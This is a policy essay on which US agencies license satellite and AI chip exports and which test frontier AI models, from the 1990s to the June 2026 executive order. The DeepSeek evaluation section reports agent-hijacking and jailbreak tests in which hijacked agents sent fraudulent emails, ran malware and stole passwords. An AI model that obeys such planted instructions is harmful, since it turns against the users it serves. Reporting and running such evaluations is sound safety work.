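In 1996, when encryption also changed departments, President Clinton moved commercial communications satellites from the State Department's Munitions List to the Commerce Control List. Congress sent them back in 1999, and most returned to Commerce in 2014. The satellites changed much less than the department in charge, so they are a fairly good test of whether it matters who issues the licenses. AI chips, whose export Commerce has controlled since 2022, show how much the licensing department can decide when the president has strong views.

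### From State to Commerce

In 1988 President Reagan decided to let China launch American satellites. Attaching a satellite to a rocket takes months of technical discussion, and the knowledge shared in those discussions can also make ballistic missiles more reliable.

State and Commerce licensed exports under different laws. According to GAO's *Change in Export Licensing Jurisdiction for Two Sensitive Dual-Use Items* (1997), State could refuse an export without considering lost sales, while Commerce had to weigh trade against security. Although State is not a security agency, it told GAO that it refused exports when the Defense Department raised significant security concerns. Commerce had no part in State's process.

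In October 1992, after a long interagency review, State transferred licensing of about half of commercial satellites to Commerce. It kept those with any of nine militarily useful features, such as resistance to jamming. The next year the United States imposed sanctions on China over its missile trade. The law allowed the government to stop satellite exports but did not require it, and the National Security Council left the decision to the two departments. State stopped approving exports of its satellites, while exports of those under Commerce continued. This is the clearest sign that jurisdiction mattered, although the comparison is imperfect because State's satellites were more sensitive.

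Commerce wanted to take over licensing of the commercial satellites that State still controlled. In October 1995 the secretary of state refused, following the advice of a group that included Defense and the NSA. Commerce appealed to the president, and Clinton decided in its favor in March 1996. Commerce later told GAO that Defense, State and Commerce had unanimously recommended the transfer. GAO replied that they had agreed only after Clinton made his decision.

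Defense and State won some concessions. A working-level committee would decide disputed satellite licenses by majority vote rather than leave them to its Commerce chair, and exporters would need a license for every destination except Canada. But GAO found in June 1998 that Defense had less influence than before the transfer.

Katherine Schinasi of the GAO told a Senate committee that, as of September 1998, neither the State Department nor the Commerce Department had ever refused a license for a satellite launch. The conditions attached to the licenses therefore mattered more than the approvals. For launches in China, State, unlike Commerce, required a separate agreement on what technical help the company could give and made exporters pay the travel costs of Defense Department monitors.

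### Two failed launches and the Cox inquiry

In January 1995 a Chinese Long March rocket carrying a Hughes satellite exploded. In February 1996 another, carrying a Loral satellite, crashed near its launch site. Both accidents killed people on the ground. Engineers from the American companies helped find the causes, which meant telling Chinese engineers what might be wrong with their rockets. Hughes cleared its disclosures with a Commerce official, who did not consult Defense or State. Loral led a review after the second crash and gave the findings to China without a license.

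In June 1998 the House created a select committee under Representative Christopher Cox to investigate. Its members concluded unanimously that both companies had given China information that could improve its rockets and missiles. The companies denied harming national security but later paid civil penalties.

Commerce licensed Hughes's satellite, but State licensed Loral's, and State's stricter rules did not stop Loral's engineers from talking, so the two cases cannot be blamed on Commerce alone. The problems extended beyond these two companies. In 1999, GAO's *Better Interagency Coordination Needed on Satellite Exports* identified possible breaches of the safeguards in 14 launch campaigns in China, Russia and Ukraine. Companies had transferred sensitive technology in at least three cases, two of which raised national security concerns.

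In October 1998, before the Cox committee had finished its work, Congress's defense authorization act became law. It returned export licensing of all commercial communications satellites to the State Department from March 15, 1999. The committee completed its classified report in January 1999 and published a version in May.

The administration had also become stricter before the transfer took effect. In February 1999 it refused to let Hughes export a $450 million satellite system for mobile phones in Asia. Defense and State had opposed the export and Commerce had supported it. Commerce was still the licensing department, so the political scandal explains the refusal better than the change of jurisdiction does.

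### Processing times

Manufacturers had preferred Commerce partly because it had deadlines and explained its refusals. GAO compared the two departments' licensing of all goods, not just satellites, in fiscal year 2000:

| | State | Commerce |
|---|---|---|
| Applications completed | 46,048 | 11,041 |
| Licensing officers | 23 | 51 |
| Average time, all applications | 46 days | 50 days |
| Share sent to other agencies | 34% | 83% |
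| Average time if sent to others | 91 days | 54 days |
| Average time if not | 23 days | 28 days |

When State consulted other agencies, as it would for a sensitive satellite, it took 37 days longer than Commerce. State's overall average was slightly faster only because it decided two-thirds of its applications alone. Space systems were among State's slowest categories.

Satellites also cost enough that State had to notify Congress before approving their export. State sent Congress about 120 applications of all kinds that year, and they took between 54 and 847 days. State's workload contributed to the delays, since each of its officers handled about 2,000 applications a year, compared with roughly 220 at Commerce. State officials said the return of satellites to its jurisdiction had also contributed.

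### Did the rules cost American companies their market?

American satellite manufacturers lost market share after 1999, though the size of the loss depends on the measure. According to the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, the American share of commercial satellite exports fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005. The American share of manufacturing revenue fell less, according to the Satellite Industry Association, from a little over 60 percent in the late 1990s to about 40 percent in the following decade.

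Under the Munitions List rules, a single controlled American part could make a whole foreign satellite subject to American export controls. The European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space responded by selling satellites that it advertised as free of such parts, and China launched several of them. This is good evidence that American companies, including component makers, lost some sales because of the rules.

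The trade group's figures do not show that the rules caused most of the decline. They start four years before the transfer, European manufacturers were merging into stronger competitors, and demand for satellites fell after the telecommunications crash of 2000 and 2001. In a survey by the Commerce Department and the Air Force, American space companies estimated that they lost about $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, or roughly $600 million a year. That is a serious loss, but the companies had an interest in a high estimate, and even their figure was small compared with the industry's total revenue.

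Security officials could accept all of this and still prefer State Department licensing, because the controls were meant to protect missile technology and American satellites stopped flying on Chinese rockets after 1999. But China kept improving its rockets, and the controls also covered sales to close allies, where the security benefit was much smaller.

In April 2012 the Defense and State Departments told Congress that most commercial communications satellites could move to the Commerce Department's export control list without harming national security. The defense act signed in January 2013 restored the president's authority to move them, and the departments issued the new rules in May 2014. The most sensitive satellites stayed under State Department control. Congress also kept the ban on exporting satellites to China or launching them there, so American companies could again export more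 easily to U.S. allies but could not regain the Chinese business behind the original dispute.

A recovery in the American market share after 2014 would have supported the industry's argument, but later figures are not a fair test because orders for large communications satellites fell sharply within a few years and companies began building small ones by the thousand.

### What happens to an AI chip application

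In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips. The next month BIS began requiring licenses to sell the most advanced AI chips to China and said it would usually refuse them. The controls therefore came from a White House strategy, although Commerce wrote and signed the rules.

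A company applies to BIS, whose licensing officer forms an initial view. BIS then sends the application to three departments:

- Defense considers the military risk.
- State considers foreign policy.
- Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, considers whether the product could help in making such weapons.

If the agencies disagree, the case can go up through the same series of committees that handled encryption, ending with the president. But Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump settled the most important questions about chips before any individual application reached that point.

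### The H20 and the H200

The rules measure a chip's "total processing performance", which is roughly the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. From October 2023 the main limit was 4,800. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed the H20 for China to stay below it:

- H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368
- H200: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

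In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that even the H20 needed a license, and the company announced a charge of up to $5.5 billion. In July Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licenses. In August Trump announced that the government would take 15 percent of the revenue. On December 8 he said Nvidia could sell the H200, which is more than six times as powerful as the H20 by this measure, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent. BIS changed its rules in January 2026 to consider such sales case by case.

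Commerce was the licensing department throughout, and its statutory duties did not change. Krasner's emphasis on the president explains these reversals much better than agency missions do.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly defended the H20 sales in July 2025 as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The Justice Department took a different tone on the day of Trump's H200 announcement, when it publicized a case against people accused of smuggling at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips and described the chips as vital to military uses of AI. The two positions can be reconciled, because a licensed sale to a known customer differs from smuggling, but prosecutors were describing the H200 as dangerous when the president had just agreed to sell it.

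Accounts of private advice are less certain, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Lutnick, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer had all advised Trump against selling China a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip. If the report is right, the commerce secretary sided with the cautious officials on that chip, though a simple reading of Miles's law would predict otherwise.

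### "Commerce has the pen"

A public quarrel followed in November 2026 over Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rented out computing power. Investigators suspected it of diverting Nvidia chips to China in violation of export controls. Megaspeed said it took its legal obligations seriously and was cooperating.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that his department, the Pentagon, State and the trade representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that cannot receive controlled American goods without a license. "But Commerce has the pen," he added (Rogelberg, 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*). *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026) called this an unusually public rebuke.

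Bessent's description was slightly incomplete. Commerce chairs the committee that controls the Entity List and publishes its decisions, but the committee adds names by majority vote. Its members come from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury, so three of the departments that Bessent named could have outvoted the other two. He did not say whether they voted. If there was no vote, either Commerce had more control over the agenda than its single vote suggests, or the other departments pressed the matter less hard than he implied.

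Commerce defended its handling of Megaspeed in a joint statement with the Justice Department, reported in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). It said it had opened an investigation of the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and Commerce agents inspected the company's sites with the Singaporean police. The Justice Department later took over the criminal case. These steps do not look like simple inaction, but they do not explain why Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List.

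Press accounts describe a sharper division. According to Rogelberg's summary of other outlets' reporting:

- *Axios* reported that Lutnick had spent months undoing efforts to hold Megaspeed accountable, and that Bessent confronted him in the White House Situation Room.
- The *New York Times* reported that Lutnick resisted canceling a $7 billion deal for Oracle to lease chips to the Chinese company Tencent.
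- Reuters reported that White House officials were considering whether to remove him.

Bessent declined to discuss the Situation Room, and these accounts may come from people on one side of the quarrel. Trump confirmed only that there was tension. He suggested that Lutnick might have delayed the restrictions to avoid damaging relations with China, and said, "I understand both sides of it".

### A Commerce rule that Treasury wrote

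Chinese companies could avoid the ban on buying advanced chips by renting them in other countries. On November 16, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed an interim rule to restrict this. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies often negotiate one another's rules, but an agency very rarely announces that others wrote its rule. The statement could be read as giving credit or declining responsibility.

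According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), the rule took effect on November 19. Its main provisions are:

- Exporters need a license if they know that chips will go to a data center providing more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. That equals about 760 H200 chips.
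- Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a license, with an exception for American-owned customers.
- Data centers already providing that much computing power to such companies must obtain a license within 90 days to continue.

The rule also applies to American chips inside foreign equipment, however small their share of its value. A similar satellite rule encouraged Thales Alenia to avoid American parts, but data centers have fewer good alternatives to Nvidia than satellite makers had to American components.

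Treasury did not always take the stricter position. Four days after the filing, Bessent said that no further limits were needed on sales of older Nvidia chips to China, according to the Associated Press article *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). He had also said that Trump wanted China to receive nothing above the H100, although Trump had approved the more advanced H200 the previous December. Either the policy had changed or Bessent had described it imprecisely.

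Congress did not want to leave the matter to the departments. The House had already passed a bill extending export controls to remote access, and senators had proposed letting Congress review licenses for advanced chips. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026), Lutnick agreed to answer questions from the Senate Banking Committee on December 17.

### The trade case and the security case

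Supporters of sales argue that Chinese revenue pays for American research, and that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips and software will have less reason to build rivals. They say a ban gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Supporters of controls reply that China will try to replace American chips whatever Washington allows, and that advanced chips sold in the meantime will train better models for its companies and armed forces. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026), the House Select Committee on the CCP welcomes the November rule on security grounds, saying it protects the American lead in AI.

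The satellite case only partly supports the trade side. Customers could soon buy comparable satellites from Europe, so American controls redirected sales without denying most buyers much. In 2026, no foreign supplier could offer China a full substitute for Nvidia's best chips, so refusing a sale probably still denied China something valuable. The argument for controls will weaken as Chinese chips improve, and the controls may speed up that improvement.

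### Who changed the outcomes?

Jurisdiction over satellite exports determined whether the 1993 sanctions blocked a satellite, who paid for the monitors, and how long an exporter waited. But a president moved satellites to Commerce, Congress moved them back, and a scandal led the government to refuse an export before the second transfer took effect. For AI chips, presidents decided the main questions while Commerce kept responsibility for licensing. A department's position seems to matter most when its superiors have left a question open, as the National Security Council did in 1993.

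The prediction that agencies' positions follow their missions fit satellites well in the 1990s but fit chips poorly. BIS wrote strict controls under Biden and looser ones under Trump, and in 2026 the Treasury, which has no obvious military mission, led the demand for action against Megaspeed. As expected, the agencies fought over signing authority. Agencies that lost formal authority still had influence, although Defense had less influence after 1996. In November 2026, Commerce kept its formal authority but issued a rule that others had written. These cases provide little evidence about secrecy, because the most candid disclosures came from GAO and a cabinet quarrel rather than from the agencies' ordinary publications.

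## The US AI Safety Institute and its security partners, 2023 to April 2026

The Commerce Department has had much less power over AI models than over AI chips. In 2023 no federal law required a company to let the government test a new model before release. That November the Biden administration announced the Center, then called the AI Safety Institute, and put it in NIST, which cannot compel companies. A year later the administration assigned most of the classified testing to the NSA and the Energy Department.

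### Why NIST got the job

In July 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher who worked at the Center from April 2024 to January 2025, explains in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025) that the companies had agreed to let the government test their newest models before release, mainly for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers. The administration created the Center to design and run these tests.

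In *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), the Commerce Department's announcement of the Center, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo justified the choice of NIST by citing its long history of developing standards. Elizabeth Kelly, the Center's first director, explained the choice more fully in *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), an interview at the Washington think tank CSIS. She said that models were changing so fast that the Center had to combine testing, research and written guidance and revise all three quickly, and that NIST's scientists could support that work. She also cited the speed of change as a reason the Center was "not a regulatory organization".

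The president also had few alternatives, because he could create an office by himself but only Congress could have given it new powers over companies. Reich recalls that Congress never authorized or funded the Center, which ran on "couch change" from Commerce's budget. Stanford paid Reich's salary. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) puts the Center's funding at $10 million and its staff at around a dozen.

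The companies liked the arrangement. Reich thought the original commitments had been easy to negotiate because a company whose model had undergone a government test could say it was not the only judge of its own work. The test might also help the company in court if the model later contributed to a disaster. After the 2024 election, groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI were asking Congress to fund the Center and make it permanent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*. Center staff worried that the public would mistake their narrow tests for proof of safety, and repeatedly said they did not certify anything.

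McBride (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST's Integrity*, argued that hosting the Center put NIST's neutrality at risk. He cited a report, based on anonymous sources, that NIST staff had threatened to resign over the appointment of Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. Christiano had worked at OpenAI and helped invent a standard method of training models on human feedback. The staff reportedly objected to his links with effective altruism, a movement that had long warned of catastrophes from AI. NIST employees had reason to be sensitive about any outside influence because the NSA's secret influence had damaged the agency's reputation.

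### The 2024 agreements

On August 29, 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to major new models from both companies before and after their public release. It would also work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks, and it planned to suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart.

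Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memorandums were not legally binding. A company that disliked the Center's suggestions could release its model anyway. By about the start of November, the Commerce Department had reported that the Center finished testing one new model before its release.

### Who tested what under the October 2024 memorandum

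On October 24, 2024, President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25, which divided the testing among several agencies. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made these assignments:

| Danger | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The Center | The NSA, through its AI Security Center |
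| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy | Energy, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration |
| Chemical and biological weapons | The Center | Energy to run a pilot project; Energy, Homeland Security and the Center to plan future tests |
| Models acting harmfully on their own | The Center | No agency named |
| Threats to privacy, civil rights and free expression | The Center, "as appropriate" | No agency named |

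The Center had the leading role. It was the government's main contact with AI companies, and if any agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the Center would normally tell the developer. Within 180 days, it had to try to test at least two models before their release. It also had to report its findings to the president every year. Other agencies had to give the Center their test results within 30 days.

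The duty to share results applied only as far as classification rules allowed, so the NSA could withhold the most sensitive part of a finding from the Center. The Energy Department would report to the president separately, with its own recommendation on whether a model needed corrective action. Any agency could also test a model before release to decide whether to buy it. The Center had no say over models for the government's own national security work. The agencies that wanted to use those models would evaluate them.

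These terms were still much better for NIST than the 1989 memorandum, which let the NSA halt a NIST project by disagreeing. In 2024 the NSA gained a specialized testing role but no power to stop the Center's work.

Biden left office before any of the testing deadlines arrived. The earliest was February 21, 2025, when the NSA was supposed to be able to run rapid classified tests of a model's usefulness for cyberattacks.

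### The TRAINS task force

On November 20, 2024, about two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election, NIST announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* names the Center as chair and lists the first members:

- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office;
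- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories;
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency, CISA;
- the National Institutes of Health.

The members planned to develop new tests together, jointly assess national security risks and red-team models, which means trying to make them do something harmful. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2024), one of the ten, sent an applied research psychologist and the leader of its investment in generative AI. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

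Much less is public about what the task force has found. The Center seems to be a fairly weak chair, since each member contributes its own experts and equipment and the Center cannot order the NSA to run a test. But the Center is a small office with no laboratory for handling nuclear secrets or live pathogens, so it could not have done this work alone, and the task force at least gave it a regular way to ask for help.

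### The five powers at the end of 2024

| Power | Who held it |
|---|---|
| Getting access | The Center, for models that companies agreed to share |
| Testing | The Center for most unclassified tests; the NSA and Energy for most classified ones |
| Setting the danger threshold | Nobody clearly. Agencies could judge that a model might "harm public safety significantly", but the memorandum gave no measure |
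| Deciding what follows | The companies. Agencies could recommend changes |
| Publishing | The Center could publish, but the memorandum's testing rules required reports only to developers, other agencies and the president |

The security agencies had gained some of the power to test models, but no agency had gained the power to stop a release. Since nobody had to decide whether to block a model, two agencies with different thresholds could avoid the conflict in the earlier 10 and 40 percent example. The Center's real advantage was that it controlled the main route to the companies, which Allison calls an action-channel. The other agencies' findings would normally reach a developer through the Center, which could make them sound more or less serious.

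### Lutnick's new mandate

Reich expected the Center to survive the change of president because it focused on national security. Kelly left, but Reich said in March 2025 that he knew of no deliberate cuts and that no company had abandoned the voluntary commitments by the time he himself left in January.

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He then gave the Center a list of tasks in which national security was more prominent than ever. It would:

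- remain the companies' main contact in the government and make voluntary agreements with them;
- lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons;
- compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, and look for back doors and foreign influence in the latter;
- work with Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies on tests;
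- oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and promote American dominance of international standards.

The new list dropped privacy, discrimination and free expression, along with any mention of models acting on their own. Carvao (2025) saw a change of priorities, from long-term risks and public accountability to innovation and speed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the same core mission under a new name. Carvao is right about the questions the Center was supposed to study, although its powers hardly changed, which supports MacKenzie's view. The theory's first prediction, that an agency's positions should outlast a change of president, fits this case poorly. Lutnick rewrote the mission within five months of Trump's inauguration, although the testing work continued. The new list lasted, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation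 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the office's autumn 2026 name, repeats it almost word for word.

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. According to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the plan asked the Center to lead the evaluation of advanced models for national security risks, including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Nine months earlier, Biden had explicitly reserved testing models for nuclear risks for the Energy Department. The Center had therefore formally gained responsibility, though the plan also called for it to work with the national security agencies.

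The plan also gave the Center other work, such as helping to gather intelligence on foreign AI projects and to write security standards for data centers that handle sensitive government work. It recommended that the Center and two other agencies prioritize research on keeping AI systems under human control, a subject close to one that Lutnick's list had omitted. The plan came with no statute making these assignments permanent.

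### The DeepSeek evaluation

The plan also required the Center to publish evaluations of Chinese models. On September 30, 2025, the Center released a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It ran them on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. Some of the benchmarks were public. The Center had built others with universities and other federal agencies and kept them private so that developers could not easily train a model on the answers.

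One group of tests measured agent hijacking. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools, such as reading a user's email. The testers exposed agents to malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task and counted how often they obeyed. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and stole passwords. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports these main results:

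| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and cyber tasks | The best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than DeepSeek's best |
| Cost for similar performance | One American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best |
| Agent hijacking | Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions |
| Openly malicious requests, with a common trick for bypassing safeguards | DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent, and American models with 8 percent |
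| Misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many |

The security findings are the most useful. The Center tested DeepSeek's most secure model, so a business using another DeepSeek model would probably have faced greater risks. Brookings, another Washington think tank, published a commentary that called the warning a public service. The findings on cost and propaganda depend more on what the Center chose to compare. It compared the price of DeepSeek's best model with that of one American model. Its propaganda test covered only one government's narratives, so it cannot show which models are most truthful in general.

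Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. That was a natural message from a department that promotes American business, and it doesn't make the measurements wrong. But anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so the Center did not need the company's cooperation and risked little by publishing the results. An equally blunt report on an American model would be stronger evidence of the Center's independence, because the company could respond by withholding its next model.

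The gap narrowed in some subjects. When the Center tested DeepSeek V4 in 2026, the model answered 90 percent of a set of difficult science questions correctly, compared with 96 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It still trailed on a cyber benchmark, scoring 32 percent to GPT-5.5's 71 percent, according to NIST.

### Testing without regulating

The first AI safety institutes had no regulatory powers. Araujo and colleagues place the American, British and Japanese institutes in this group and contrast them with the European Union's AI Office, which does regulate. The American institute's lack of regulatory powers was partly a deliberate choice. Companies are more willing to show an unreleased model to scientists than to officials who might ban it, and researchers who do not have to defend each judgment in court can change their tests as quickly as the models change.

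Critics thought this kind of cooperation would fail when it mattered most. A few days after Biden's memorandum, the Future of Life Institute (2024), a group that campaigns on AI risk, called for compulsory requirements. Araujo and colleagues also report a worry that closeness to industry might make the institutes less impartial. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concluded that the Center had the right expertise but lacked money, authority and influence, and pointed out that neither the companies nor other federal agencies were legally required to listen to it.

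Voluntary access lasted longer than a strict critic would have predicted. It survived a change of president, and in 2026 a Commerce spokesperson told Axios that the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements had been renegotiated and were still in force (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). Reich's account of the companies' motives explains why. But those motives are strongest when the tests go well. A company about to lose months of sales over a bad result would have much more reason to stop cooperating, and no Center test is publicly known to have stopped a release in these years.

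The criticism also combines two separate weaknesses. The Center had no power over companies because its founders chose not to give it any. It was weak inside the government because Congress had never written it into law, so the commerce secretary could change its mission with a press release and the White House could intervene in who ran it. A statute could have protected its budget and tasks without letting it regulate anyone. In 2024 the House Science Committee approved a bill to authorize a similar center, but the bill had not become law by January 2026.

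### Four days in April

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to direct the Center. According to a *Washington Post* report summarized in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), he started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, April 23. The *Post*'s anonymous sources said officials were concerned about his work for Anthropic, which had been fighting bitterly with the administration for months. MeriTalk, also citing the *Post*, reported that the White House had only just realized he had worked there.

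A Commerce official described the episode more gently, telling the Daily Signal (*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Mitchell, 2026) that the department had decided to go in a different direction and thanking Burns for his willingness to serve. In this version, Burns was still going through the hiring process when Commerce selected Chris Fall instead. The two accounts differ on who made the decision and whether Burns had started the job. The *Post*'s version explains the timing better, since a department rarely changes its mind about a director in his first week without outside pressure.

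There was a legitimate reason to hesitate over Burns, because the Center was then assessing the security risks of new models such as Anthropic's Mythos, and as director he would have been judging his former employer's work. The usual remedy is for an official to stay out of decisions about that one company. Excluding everyone with such a background would deprive the Center of most people who know how to test the most advanced models, since they learned to do it at the companies that build them. Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, was still the Center's head of AI safety that July.

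## The 2026 contest over who tests frontier models

Mythos, one of the models the Center was assessing when the White House pushed Burns out, had alarmed officials across the government. In April 2026 Anthropic said the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release publicly. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, Mythos had found more than 10,000 zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) across every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it only to vetted organizations for security testing, through Project Glasswing.

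The Trump administration had mostly left AI companies alone until then. Because of Mythos, many officials came to believe that the government should examine such models before release, but they disagreed about which agencies should do it. Security officials wanted the intelligence agencies to take the lead, because those agencies already knew how to break into computers and defend them. Commerce officials pointed out that they already had a testing office. Pro-industry aides in the White House worried that any regulation would cause American companies to lose their lead over China.

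### An announcement that lasted three days

On May 5 the Center announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it test their models before release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so it now had voluntary access to models from most of the leading American developers.

In *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, Uren (2026) describes the rest of that week. On the day of the announcement, Politico reported that the administration was considering a government vetting process for new models. By Thursday the administration was distancing itself from tighter regulation. On Friday the Center removed the announcement from its website, and a lobbyist told Politico that "there is no clarity" because factions in the White House disagreed.

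The Center's staff removed the page without learning why. Gold's *'It feels like early COVID'* reported in August that, according to sources who later spoke to CNN, the White House had asked for the removal because the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump planned to sign. The agreements seem to have survived, since many people in the industry were still citing them that month as a reason to make the Center their main contact. But the Center lost its public claim to the job of testing frontier models just as officials were deciding who should have it.

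The *Washington Post* reported that the administration was sharply split over a plan to give intelligence agencies a bigger role in evaluating models. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, quotes one person who called the struggle between Commerce officials and national security aides a "knife fight". Around the same time, the boldest proposal for moving the work to intelligence agencies came from National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who works in the White House and runs no intelligence agency. He proposed a large evaluation center inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the NSA and the other intelligence agencies.

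### The signing that Trump canceled

Trump was due to sign the executive order on May 21. He canceled the signing at the last minute, saying he worried that the order could weaken America's lead in AI. Allies of Silicon Valley inside the administration had lobbied against it, arguing that it resembled the Biden order on AI that Trump had repealed on his first day in office.

According to The Next Web, a draft that Axios had obtained would have created a framework for evaluating advanced models before release, required reports from the companies developing the most powerful systems, and given the Center a formal mandate. Congress had never written the Center into law, so the mandate would have been valuable to it.

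Twelve days later, on June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The final order gave the Center no formal mandate and imposed no reporting requirement on companies.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the order, the part that deals with testing, takes up less than two pages in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

Its opening clause gave Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA's director) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) 60 days, until August 1, to do the work. They had to consult the White House chief of staff (through Cairncross), the president's science and technology assistant (Michael Kratsios) and the Commerce Department (through the director of NIST). Under Biden's 2024 memorandum, the Center had been the companies' main contact, and the other agencies had sent it their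 results. The new order did not name the Center and gave NIST, its parent body, only an advisory role.

Clause (a) requires both a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The clause gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director, who must consult Cairncross, Kratsios, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials. This list omits NIST and Treasury, although Treasury comes first among the departments in charge.

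"Such a determination" could mean deciding where the threshold lies, whether a particular model has crossed it, or when to share results. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, took it to be about sharing. The threshold reading is more natural, because clause (a) uses the verb "determine" only for the threshold. An agency that sets a classified threshold and helps run the classified tests will strongly influence which models cross it. On every reading, the NSA's director makes the decision and doesn't have to ask NIST first.

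Clause (b) describes a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a company can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are counted back from a model's release to selected organizations, not from its public release. A company that planned to give a model to selected banks and hospitals on September 1 could give the government access from August 2, and the public might get the model weeks or months later. Thirty days is the maximum, so a company could offer three and still be within the framework. The arrangement looks much like Project Glasswing, except that the government gets access first and has a say in who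 else gets early access.

Clause (c) states that nothing in section 3 authorizes compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. But a later section preserves departments' existing powers under other laws. That same month, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models.

### Who held the five powers after June 2

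| Power | October 2024 memorandum | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Getting access | The Center, for models that companies agreed to share | "The Federal Government", if companies agree; the order names no agency to receive the model |
| Testing | The Center for most unclassified tests; the NSA and Energy for most classified ones | Treasury, the NSA and CISA for classified cyber tests; nothing on other dangers |
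| Setting the danger threshold | Nobody clearly | The NSA's director, for cyber capabilities |
| Deciding what follows | The companies | The companies, with government help in choosing early partners |
| Publishing | The Center could publish | No duty to publish; agencies share assessments "as appropriate" |

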